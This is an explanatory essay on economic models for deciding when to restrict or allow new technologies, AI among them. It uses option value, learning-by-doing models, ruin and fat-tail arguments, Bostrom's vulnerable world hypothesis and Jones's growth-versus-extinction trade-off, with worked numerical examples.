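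They point out that the shutdown's 1,280 deaths exceed the number caused by the accident. Most of the accident's deaths came from the evacuation, itself a precaution, and very few if any from radiation. But the shutdown couldn't undo that accident. It could only make another one less likely, so a government needs to weigh the 1,280 deaths against the reduction in that risk multiplied by the likely harm from another accident, which could have been milder or much worse.

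Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2019) attempted such a comparison in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. Using hourly data from power plants, they estimated how each plant would have operated if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The additional air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, and the total cost was about \$12 billion a year. Even the highest estimates they found for the benefits of avoiding accidents and nuclear waste were far smaller than this cost.

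These are estimates from models, and someone who gives special weight to the risk of a very large accident could still prefer the shutdown. But engineers had decades of experience operating nuclear reactors and knew what would replace them. The downsides of caution were therefore unusually easy to predict, and both governments accepted them in response to a vivid disaster.

### What carries over to AI

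The record can't be used to estimate a general error rate for either default. Supporters of permissionless innovation chose the internet because it succeeded, and the European Environment Agency chose asbestos because the warnings were right. A lawmaker who reads only one set of examples will overestimate how often one kind of error occurs. The studies of drugs, apps and power plants are more useful because researchers tried to estimate what would have happened under another rule, but the studies cover only a few cases.

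Still, the German and Japanese estimates indicate that restrictions can kill people, and the histories of asbestos and DES show that a long period without proof of harm isn't evidence of safety.

For many uses of AI, the internet is a reasonable guide. If a company releases an AI tool for planning holidays, the plausible harms are wasted money and leaked data, and regulators can still correct the next product after a mistake in one. The GDPR evidence suggests that heavy obligations on such products could prevent many launches, including some that would have become popular. Even here, the American example supports having some rules, since the FCC had to stop AT&T from controlling what people could connect to its network.

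Drug approval is a closer precedent than the early internet for a frontier model that might help somebody make a pathogen, because testers can look for a particular hazard before release. The analogy is limited because doctors could stop prescribing thalidomide once they knew it caused birth defects, but a developer can't recall a model whose parameters thousands of people have downloaded, and an epidemic would continue even after the company corrected its product.

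None of the cases is a catastrophe that destroyed the society in which it happened, but this is weak evidence that such catastrophes are very unlikely. If each of 100 important technologies had carried an independent 3% chance of ending civilisation, the probability of surviving all of them would be $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. Surviving all 100 would therefore barely rule out a 3% risk from each at the usual 5% significance level. The real record is even weaker evidence, because only survivors can compile it and because AI may differ from every technology in it.

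## How learning and irreversibility change the choice

The earlier comparisons assume the regulator's choice is final. In practice, officials can hold a model back this year and allow it next year, or allow it now and withdraw it later. Revisiting the choice helps only if they know more by then and can still change course, so the better default depends partly on how people learn about a harm and whether they can undo it.

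### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of being able to revisit a decision about land use. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) addressed a complaint that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as if it were certain. It considered a tract of land that people can develop now, develop later or preserve. If they preserve the land, they can still develop it later, but they can't reverse development.

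OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that could become farmland. The farmland would be worth 50 in each of two periods, or 100 in total. The forest is worth 20 in the first period. In the second, there is a 40% chance that biologists find valuable genes in it, which would make it worth 150, and a 60% chance that it is worth only 10. The forest's expected value over both periods is 20 + 66 = 86, so a government that has to decide once and for all should clear the forest.

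Now suppose the government can wait one period, and the biologists will have finished their work by then. It will keep the forest if they find the genes and clear it if they don't. Waiting is worth

$$20 + 0.4\times150 + 0.6\times50 = 110,$$

which is more than the 100 from clearing the forest immediately. The option value is 110 − 86 = 24, the amount that the chance to act on new information adds to the value of leaving the forest alone. The calculation uses only averages, so the government doesn't have to dislike risk for the option to be worth something.

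Option value is never negative, but other considerations can outweigh it. If the farmland were worth 70 in the first period, clearing the forest would bring in 120, and the government should clear it at once even though the option value would still be 24. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, correct a critic who had confused option value with the net benefit of preservation. They point out that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that people should avoid every irreversible action.

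The option also loses its value if nobody learns. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) shows that Arrow and Fisher's option value has the same form as the value of postponing a business investment, and that both depend on learning by waiting. If no biologist studies the forest, waiting is worth only 86 and the government should clear it. Similarly, a regulator who delays an AI model for a year gains no option value unless someone uses the year to study the model.

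### Whether more knowledge to come means stricter limits now

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) show that expecting scientists to learn more about a risk does not always justify stricter early limits. They compare how much people should consume at the start in two economies where a product may turn out to be toxic. The risk is the same in both, but scientists will learn more about it before the second period in only one. The damage depends on accumulated consumption, as it does with carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

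The prospect of better information has two opposite effects on how much people sacrifice today. They can expect to make better decisions later, so they have less reason to make sacrifices now. But they will also react to the news, for example by consuming much more if it is good, so their future exposure to the risk becomes more variable. That variability gives prudent people a reason to hold back today.

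The balance depends on how people value consumption. Economists measure risk aversion by $A=-v''/v'$ and prudence by $P=-v'''/v''$, where $v$ is the utility people get from consumption. In the standard cases that Gollier and colleagues study, better information justifies lower early consumption only if $P>2A$. In the most common family of utility functions, $A=\gamma/c$ and $P=(\gamma+1)/c$, where $c$ is consumption and $\gamma$ is a constant called relative risk aversion. The condition then becomes $\gamma<1$, which means that when people's consumption doubles, the value they place on an extra dollar falls by less than half. Published estimates of $\gamma$ run from 0.1 to 100, so nobody knows whether the condition holds.

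Irreversibility adds a separate reason for restraint, because people can't remove the accumulated toxin. In a numerical example with $\gamma=0.5$, scientists start with even odds between two levels of toxicity, and their research will move the odds to 70:30 one way or the other. The prospect of this research cuts optimal consumption in the first period from 10 to 4 if the damage is reversible, and to less than 2 if it isn't. With $\gamma=2$, the prospect of research raises early consumption if the damage is reversible, and can raise or lower it if the damage is irreversible. Therefore, someone who argues for strict limits on AI because scientists will soon know much more needs another premise, such as that the damage will be hard to undo.

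### Restrictions that are hard to undo

Restrictions can also be irreversible. Gollier and colleagues cite the economist Charles Kolstad, who observed that a country can't quickly get rid of its pollution-control equipment if it later learns that the pollution does little damage. In his model, this makes early precaution a mistake. The OECD describes both kinds of irreversibility in climate policy, where governments can't recover what they spend on cutting emissions or reverse the warming that occurs while they wait.

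AI rules create similar commitments. When a legislature requires licences, companies hire compliance staff, and those that have paid for a licence have a reason to oppose competition from unlicensed firms. If a country bans a line of research, its researchers may move abroad and stay there. Agencies seldom revise their rules, as the Deloitte survey found, so a rule that legislators describe as temporary may stay in force. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports whichever choice is easier to reverse, which isn't always the restriction.

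A permission can also become irreversible. In *The social control of technology* (1980), Collingridge described the dilemma of control. People can easily change a technology early in its life, but they can't yet predict its social effects. By the time they discover the bad effects, the technology is often so embedded in the economy and society that "its control is extremely difficult" (quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that this is partly because people and institutions adapt to the technology, and those who benefit from it then resist controls. Collingridge wanted people to keep technologies correctable after they had spread, and didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem.

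Collingridge's dilemma is a problem for arguments that rely on option value. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land, while Collingridge assumed that people discover a technology's effects by using it. In 1985, Fisher and Hanemann called these independent and dependent learning. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but biologists can look for medicinal plants without clearing the forest. The case for some development is stronger if development is the only way to learn. Fisher and Hanemann thought that most environmental questions were more like the plant example. Economists now disagree about which example AI resembles.

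### Acemoglu and Lensman: learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume people learn about AI's dangers by waiting. Their model economy has many sectors, such as education and banking, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, but each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If a disaster happens, sectors that haven't switched suffer no damage. Some that have switched can switch back, but others are stuck with the new technology.

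A sector should adopt the new technology when

$$\alpha Q_N-Q_O>\mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-\alpha)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

The left side is this year's gain from switching. $Q_O$ and $Q_N$ are the quality of the old and new technologies, and $\alpha$ measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck. It is the product of the current probability that the technology is dangerous ($\mu$), the yearly rate at which a real danger would become apparent ($\lambda$), the chance that the sector can't switch back ($\eta$) and the loss in the brackets. A stuck sector permanently loses the old technology's output and suffers damage of $\delta Q_N$ a year, which the new technology's output only partly offsets. Dividing each yearly loss by the discount rate $\rho$ minus the technology's growth rate, $g_O$ or $g_N$, gives its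 present value.

As time passes, $\mu$ falls and the new technology's advantage grows, so each sector should eventually switch to it. The sectors that would lose least from a disaster should switch first.

Surprisingly, faster improvement can justify slower adoption. The damage is proportional to what the technology can do, so it grows as the technology improves. At a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that starts at \$1 a year has a present value of about \$71 if it grows by 2.6% a year, and \$500 if it grows by 3.8%. The benefits also grow, but a short delay loses few of them because most are far in the future.

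In the numerical example, the old technology improves by 2% a year and there is a 20% chance that the new one is dangerous. If it is, the danger takes 20 years on average to appear, half of the sectors using the new technology then cannot stop using it, and the damage is between one and five times their output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. According to the adoption condition, the first sectors should switch to the faster-improving technology earlier, after about 9 years instead of 18, but half of all sectors should have switched only after about 48 years instead of 35.

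These numbers don't give a timetable for AI. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one and is only 6% better after ten years at the lower growth rate, so society loses very little by waiting. The higher growth rate is also just below the discount rate, where the effect is strongest. The result also requires the damage to exceed what the technology produces. In sectors where the damage is smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement justifies faster adoption. The narrower lesson for AI is that the promise of rapid progress isn't by itself a reason to hurry if that progress also makes a lasting disaster worse.

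They also show that companies adopt a technology too early if they ignore part of the damage to others, as with the AI tool that made fraud easier. But their case for waiting depends on the assumption that people learn equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They made this assumption for simplicity, and because people may recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, which would be a reason to experiment in a few sectors.

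### Gans: learning by doing

The economist Joshua Gans (2024) reverses that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He assumes that people can discover a harm only by using the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. If a regulator can withdraw the technology later, this is a reason to adopt it faster, because people get the benefits sooner and also learn sooner whether they should stop.

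If adoption is irreversible, the effect depends on what the regulator believed beforehand. An optimistic regulator, who would have allowed full use, has a reason to limit use until more is known. A pessimistic regulator, who would have allowed none, may allow a little to learn more. The version Gans published in 2025 also concludes that learning by doing generally favours acceleration, especially when adoption is reversible.

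*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, an Economic Policy summary of his argument, applies it to the proposal for a pause. A pause makes sense if people can learn about the harms while it lasts. If they can't, they'll face the same decision when it ends, unless they are worried enough to give up the technology altogether.

### One tool, four verdicts

A simple version of Gans's model shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose an AI tool would bring a benefit of 1 in each of two periods if everyone used it. With probability $m$ it is harmful and also does damage of 3 per period, for a net loss of 2. Gains and losses in the second period count 0.9 times as much as those in the first. A regulator decides what share $x$ of full use to allow in the first period. If nobody could learn whether the tool is harmful, the regulator should allow it when $1-3m$ is positive,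 or when $m$ is below about 0.333.

Start with a tool that the regulator can withdraw and whose harms appear only in use. Full use reveals in the first period whether the tool is harmful, and the regulator then keeps it only if it is harmless. The total payoff is

$$(1-3m)+0.9(1-m)=1.9-3.9m,$$

which is positive up to $m=0.487$. Partial use is never the best choice here, because it brings less information and nothing is lost by being able to withdraw a larger amount. At $m=0.4$ the first period brings an average loss of 0.2, but the chance to continue with a harmless tool is worth 0.54, so the regulator should accept the loss.

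Now suppose that use reveals nothing, but a laboratory has a 50% chance of detecting the harm by the end of the first period. If the tool is reversible, allowing it now changes neither what the regulator will know nor what it can do later. Only the first period's payoff matters, so the regulator should allow the tool now if $m$ is at most 0.333 and wait otherwise. If it waits and the laboratory finds nothing, the probability of harm falls to $0.5m/(1-0.5m)$, which is low enough to allow the tool if $m$ was at most 0.5.

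The calculation is longer when use is irreversible and people learn by doing. A harmful tool reveals itself with probability $x$, but the regulator can't reduce its use below $x$ afterwards. If no harm appears, the regulator allows full use. The total payoff is

$$V(x)=x(1-3m)+0.9\left[(1-m)-2m(1-x)-2mx^2\right].$$

The terms in the brackets stand for a harmless tool in full use, a harmful one that escapes notice and goes into full use, and a harmful one that people notice but can't remove. The payoff is highest at

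$$x^*=\frac{1-1.2m}{3.6m}.$$

This formula gives full use up to $m=0.208$ and partial use above that, with the permitted share falling to about 41% at about $m=0.375$. At that point even the best level of partial use has a total payoff of zero, so beyond it the regulator should allow none, and the share drops straight from about 41% to zero.

With irreversible use and the laboratory test, the total payoff is

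$$x(1-3.9m)+0.9(1-2m).$$

The regulator should allow full use now up to $m=0.256$. Above that it should wait, and allow the tool after a clean test if $m$ was no higher than 0.5.

| Can the regulator reverse use? | How people learn | Full use now if $m$ is at most | Verdict at $m=0.3$ | Verdict at $m=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | By doing | 0.487 | Full use now | Full use now |
| Yes | By waiting | 0.333 | Full use now | Wait for the test |
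| No | By doing | 0.208 | 59% of full use now | No use |
| No | By waiting | 0.256 | Wait for the test | Wait for the test |

These thresholds follow from the payoffs, but some of the formulas in the 2024 draft do not. A sign error in the draft would raise the first threshold from 0.487 to 0.905. The draft's formula would also allow partial irreversible use up to a threshold of 0.424 instead of 0.375, although any level of use above zero has a negative total payoff between those two thresholds.

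At $m=0.4$, a regulator that can't reverse use and can't learn without it faces Collingridge's dilemma. It refuses a tool that has a 60% chance of being harmless, and never finds out whether it was. The example also reproduces the pattern Gans describes. Without learning, the regulator would allow full use at $m=0.3$ and none at $m=0.35$. With irreversible learning by doing, it should allow 59% at $m=0.3$ and 46% at $m=0.35$.

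A better laboratory test strengthens the case for waiting, but it also justifies allowing more tools after testing. If the test detected 90% of harmful tools instead of 50%, the highest prior probability of harm at which irreversible use now is justified would fall from 0.256 to 0.216. After a clean result, the highest prior probability at which allowing the tool is justified would rise from 0.5 to 0.83.

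With irreversible learning by doing, the best choice also depends on how much use it takes to learn. Fisher and Hanemann raised this question about land, and exploratory wells show that a little development can teach a lot. If 5% of full use were enough to reveal any harm, a pilot of that size would have a total payoff of 0.49 at $m=0.4$, compared with zero for refusing the tool. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends such small-scale experiments instead of a pause. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that regulators choose between immediate release and a limited trial, and use the results of any trial to decide on public release. Caps on the number of users apply the same idea. But a small pilot won't reveal harms that appear only when most people use a tool, such as effects on a job market.

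### Which assumptions fit which AI activities

Suppose a company adds a homework tutor to its chatbot. The tutor runs on the company's computers, so the company can switch it off the same day. Gans notes that generative AI might demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, but might also give them new, personalised ways to learn. Laboratory studies can measure the direct effects, but not those that emerge as people adapt. The tutor is therefore close to a case of reversible learning by doing, which favours release, provided somebody collects evidence about what happens to the pupils.

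Adoption becomes harder to reverse as people come to rely on a product. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which may be unable to stop using language models even if it becomes clear that the models harm learning. Withdrawing one company's AI tutor is easy, but a school system would struggle to change back once it had rebuilt its lessons and exams around such tutors. A regulator who relies on reversibility therefore has to act on bad results before people depend on the product this heavily.

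An open-weights release, in which a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, is irreversible from the first day. But the developer can learn a lot beforehand. It can test the model for known hazards, and it can first offer the model on its own computers, where it can learn from how people use it and still withdraw it. These steps won't reveal everything, because people who download the parameters can remove the safeguards and run the model without supervision, but testers can try to remove the safeguards from a copy themselves. The case for waiting is therefore strong when tests are informative and the model could do serious damage. It is much weaker if the parameters of an equally capable model are already public, since waiting then prevents little harm.

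Training a frontier model is harder to classify. Developers can study smaller models first, but they may have to train the large one to find out exactly what it can do. That is learning by doing, though it is more like drilling an exploratory well than releasing a product, because the company can keep the finished model on its own machines or delete it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn just as fast without adoption. That could still hold while nobody outside the company uses the model. The assumption fits a halt to training less well, because a halt would remove one source of evidence, even if researchers kept studying existing models.

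Training can't be undone if someone steals the parameters, the company loses control of the model, or the result shows competitors how to build their own. A regulator who wants to allow training because it is informative should therefore check the company's security before training starts. The example's verdicts also assume damage of 3 for a benefit of 1, so they are little help if losing control of the model could cause unlimited damage.

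## Why catastrophic harm may need a different rule

The threshold in $p > F/(F+M)$ already falls as $M$, the loss from a missed danger, grows. Several writers think putting a large $M$ into the formula isn't enough when the harm could be catastrophic. Some argue that people can't recover from such a loss, and others that past data are almost no help in estimating how likely it is.

### Ruin and repeated risks

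In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that anyone proposing an activity that risks ruin should have to show with near-certainty that it is safe, however large its benefits. A gambler is ruined when he loses everything and has to stop playing. For humanity, ruin would mean extinction or something close to it. They assume that the harm could spread worldwide, that it would be permanent, and that people who accept one small risk of ruin will accept the next on the same grounds.

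A 1% risk of ruin may look acceptable, because society has a 99% chance of surviving it. But if society takes 100 such risks, and they are independent of one another, its chance of surviving them all is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.366,$$

or about 37%. A risk of one in ten thousand leads to the same 37% after 10,000 exposures.

Averages can hide the risk of ruin. Suppose each gamble has a 1% chance of destroying society and otherwise makes it 10% richer. Average wealth across all possible outcomes then grows by 8.9% a round, and after 100 rounds it is about 5,000 times its starting level. That average combines a 37% chance of being almost 14,000 times richer with a 63% chance of having nothing. An investor with shares in many companies can receive something close to the average, because gains on some offset losses on others. Humanity can't spread its risk this way because it has only one civilisation.

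The arithmetic is correct, but ruin becomes certain in the long run only if the risks don't shrink fast enough. If the first risk is 1% and each later one is half as large as the one before, the chance of surviving all of them is about 98%, no matter how many there are. The argument therefore supports a limit on the total risk from all technologies more clearly than a ban on every technology that adds to that total.

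Taleb and colleagues also argue that a permanent harm is infinitely bad, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Sunstein's objection to strong precaution applies here, because doing nothing may also carry some chance of ending humanity. Every option then has an infinite expected loss. A defender could say that society should choose whichever option makes ruin least likely. That rule is usable, but it will sometimes favour the new technology.

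### Losses too rare to have happened yet

Human weight has what statisticians call thin tails. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, so a reasonably large sample gives a good estimate of the average. Wealth has fat tails. A single person can own more than the poorest two billion combined, so a sample with no billionaires gives an average that is much too low.

The damage from accidents could follow either pattern. In this invented example, an accident that costs ten times as much is only five times as rare:

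| Cost of the accident | How often it happens | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| \$1 billion | Once in 10 years | \$0.1 billion |
| \$10 billion | Once in 50 years | \$0.2 billion |
| \$100 billion | Once in 250 years | \$0.4 billion |
| \$1 trillion | Once in 1,250 years | \$0.8 billion |
| \$10 trillion | Once in 6,250 years | \$1.6 billion |

The true average is \$3.1 billion a year, and the three largest kinds of accident account for 90% of it. But there is a 78% chance that none of those three has happened in the past 50 years. A regulator who relied on a typical 50-year record would estimate the average at about \$0.3 billion.

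In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that more research can't fully solve this problem. He supposes that scientists have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from a limited number of observations. Their estimate might be too low, and allowing for that makes extreme outcomes more likely than they would be if the spread were known. More observations improve estimates of the middle of the range, but they include few or no extreme events. In his model, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption becomes infinite unless the analyst limits how bad a catastrophe can be.

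The answer then depends heavily on that limit. In one of Weitzman's examples, there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If society would give up 1% of its consumption to reduce such a risk by 0.001 percentage points, it should be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption to remove the whole 0.5%. If it would give up only 0.1% for the same small reduction, the figure drops to about 33%.

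Weitzman wanted to move the burden of proof onto analysts who leave out extreme outcomes, who would have to explain why those outcomes don't matter. He admitted he didn't know how much extra caution his argument justified, and worried that a principle based on it could "freeze all progress if taken too literally".

Taleb and colleagues disagree with Weitzman about genetically modified crops, although both sides appeal to evolution. Taleb and colleagues think the crops clearly fall under the precautionary principle, because they can spread uncontrollably and haven't gone through the long natural selection that wild plants have. They would leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, since an accident there does local damage. Weitzman thinks a disaster from the crops is extremely unlikely, because countless mutations have already occurred in nature and wild plants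 would probably outcompete the modified ones. General arguments about ruin and fat tails can't settle this disagreement, which depends on how the particular technology could cause a catastrophe.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

Maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, needs no probabilities. As a general rule it gives absurd advice, since anyone who followed it would turn down a wonderful job in another city because the plane there might crash. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limited it to decisions that meet four conditions, three of which he adapted from John Rawls:

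- People have no reliable information about the probabilities.
- They care relatively little about what they might gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have possible outcomes that they could not accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The job offer doesn't meet the conditions for using maximin, because airlines publish accident rates and the job matters a lot. AI may also fail the second condition, that the potential gains matter little to the person deciding. A comfortable, healthy person might care little about faster economic growth, but someone with an incurable disease could care a great deal about what AI might add to medicine. Maximin also needs a cautious option whose worst case is acceptable. If halting AI could leave the world without a defence against a severe pandemic, comparing worst cases doesn't clearly favour a halt.

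Gardiner thought that his principle matched people's intuitions about the standard environmental cases. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this and argues that a few separate precautionary practices from navigation match those intuitions better.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) proposes a less demanding rule, which is to take precautions against the worst case whenever catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons: people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, politicians delay when the burdens are immediate and the benefits come much later, and sometimes nobody knows the probabilities. Only the last is a reason to depart from ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, since the other two are reasons to do it properly. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) separates this principle from one for irreversible harm,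 which is based on option value.

### When one invention is enough

Trial and error works only if a society survives its errors. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would happen if a single invention made survival impossible. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

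Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which physicists in the 1930s found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. He thinks that more than one person in a million may be willing to cause mass destruction whatever the punishment, which means over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Liability wouldn't deter them, and regulators couldn't withdraw the method once it was known.

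His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at policing and at cooperating with one another. By devastation he means at least 15% of the world's population dying, or an equally bad event such as global output falling by more than half for over a decade. He considers this an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

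The economist Robin Hanson replies in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he has seen no data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also argues that extreme cases are a poor basis for general policy. The lack of such data is a good reason to doubt that the danger is growing steadily, but it is weaker evidence against a sudden dangerous discovery, which wouldn't show up in past data.

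Even if Bostrom is right, that doesn't justify a general ban on new technology. He says that stopping all technological development would do so much harm that it would count as an existential catastrophe. He prefers to slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own synthesis machines. But he thinks complete protection against black balls that individuals can use would take something like constant surveillance of everyone. He calculates that if everyone wore cameras and microphones costing about \$140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1% of world output. He largely sets aside the drawbacks, but they are serious, because a government with such a system might be impossible to remove.

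### Very small probabilities

If a possible catastrophe is bad enough, almost any scenario involving it seems to justify a ban. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the economist William Nordhaus raises this objection to Weitzman, using the example of an asteroid that would cost \$10 trillion to deflect. He points out that on Weitzman's usual assumptions, society should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in $10^{1,000,000}$.

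The absurd result comes from treating zero consumption as infinitely bad. If extinction is extremely but not infinitely bad, a small enough probability no longer justifies the expense. Nordhaus also shows that fat tails don't by themselves make the expected loss infinite. Suppose the probability density of very low consumption $c$ is proportional to $c^k$, so that a smaller $k$ means a fatter tail. With relative risk aversion $\gamma$ above 1, the expected loss is finite as long as $\gamma < k+2$. He adds that Weitzman's theorem doesn't include policies. If no policy can prevent the worst outcome, that outcome shouldn't affect the choice between policies.

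Philosophers usually answer the objection with a plausibility test. Hopster explains that Gardiner's version requires outcomes to be realistic, and that Henry Shue calls his own an "anti-paranoia requirement". A regulator could ask for a mechanism that experts find credible and ignore a danger that someone has merely imagined.

A numerical cut-off is risky because small risks add up. If regulators ignored every risk of ruin below 1%, a society could take 100 independent risks of 0.5% each and face a 39% chance of ruin in total. Any cut-off should therefore apply to the combined risk, or be low enough to allow for the number of risks people are likely to take.

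### Catastrophes that AI might prevent

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) call the argument from catastrophic harm theoretically sound but doubt that it has obvious implications for AI. They aren't convinced that the risks are "more infinite than the potential benefits", because powerful AI in the right hands might prevent a nuclear war or a global pandemic. A richer society might also spend more on preventing catastrophes.

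This objection is strong against anyone who looks only at the risks of going ahead. Suppose humanity without AI has a 0.2% chance of extinction each year, and AI would cut this to 0.1% but add a one-off 1% risk of extinction. Humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years would be about 90.5% without AI and 94.2% with it, so a society that wanted above all to avoid ruin should build it.

Humanity might still do better to wait. In this example, each year of delay exposes humanity to an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk. If safety research could reduce the one-off risk by more than that per year, the delay would improve the chance of survival. The possible benefits are therefore a good argument against a permanent ban, but a much weaker one against a pause that researchers would use well.

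Taleb and colleagues instead prefer to remove the cause of a danger. They distrust attempts to counter it with a complicated new technology, because the technology may create systemic risks of its own. That advice is hard to follow for a natural pandemic, which has no human cause to remove, but it is still a reason to check whether a narrower tool, such as an AI system that only designs vaccines, could provide most of the protection.

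### Restraint in one country

Winter and Bullock also argue that if liberal democracies restrict AI, research will almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. Whether restraint reduces the risk depends on how the rival responds. Suppose one country's project has a 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe and a less careful rival's project has a 3% chance. If the rival would go ahead either way, the combined risk is about 4.9%, and the first country can lower it to 3% by stopping. If the first country's success would lead the rival to give up, stopping raises the risk from 2% to 3%.

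Bostrom uses the Manhattan Project to show how rivalry can overcome caution. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it wouldn't. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had instead shown a 1% chance of destroying all life, and ten more years of study could have resolved the uncertainty. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

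The calculations could also have been wrong. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It reached 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

The objection about rivals is an argument for international agreements and for safeguards that don't slow a country down much. It doesn't reduce the danger, and each country can cite the other's ambitions as a reason to continue.

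### Probabilities that experts dispute

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* acknowledges that scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence and how likely that is. A regulator only needs to know whether the probability is high enough to justify restriction, so critics are wrong to infer from this disagreement that any calculation using such a probability is worthless. If a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for restriction is about 0.1%, so estimates of 1% and 20% both support it. An estimate of 0.001% doesn't, so disagreement matters when estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

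A regulator who can't tell which expert is right might average their estimates. If estimates of 10% and 0.01% seem equally credible, the average is about 5%, which is half the higher estimate but 500 times the lower one. A single alarming estimate can therefore dominate the decision, so regulators should examine the reasons behind it instead of just averaging it in.

### Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction

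In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) rejects the idea that extinction is infinitely bad and calculates how much risk would be worth taking. He starts from the value Americans place on a year of their own lives, which is around \$250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. He then assumes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Under these assumptions, society should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, which is the ratio of the 10% growth to the 1% risk.

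In Jones's model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. How long society should use it depends on $\gamma$, relative risk aversion. With logarithmic utility ($\gamma=1$), an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a 33% total risk of extinction. If $\gamma=2$, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much after consumption doubles, and society should stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total risk of 4%. If $\gamma=3$, the total risk it should accept falls to 2%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society shouldn't use the AI at all, because the ratio of growth to risk is 5 and a year of life is already worth 6 times a year's consumption. Jones says both yearly risks are made up for illustration.

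In his second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking if the alternative is an economy that grows by 2% a year and in which 1% of people die each year.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
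| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With $\gamma$ at 2 or 3, even infinite consumption hardly raises the acceptable risk, because there is a limit to how much consumption can benefit a person. Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk a great deal. It doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and people who value life highly will accept a substantial risk of death for a good chance of living twice as long.

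Jones's model can also produce something like Taleb's conclusion. If people give future generations almost as much weight as themselves, and AI doesn't reduce mortality, the acceptable risk falls towards zero. But if AI halves the death rate, giving future generations more weight raises the acceptable risk, because all of them would live longer too. In one such case, with infinite consumption and $\gamma=2$, it rises to 91%.

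These results compare adopting AI with never adopting it. Jones notes that investment in safety might lower the risk, in which case it could be better to wait. A risk below the figure in the table therefore doesn't necessarily justify going ahead now. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than the table suggests.

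### Values and facts

The columns of Jones's table differ in what AI would achieve, which is a question of fact. The rows differ in how much people value extra consumption, which is a question of values, although economists can study people's choices to learn what they value. How much weight to give future generations, and whether extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive, are also questions of values.

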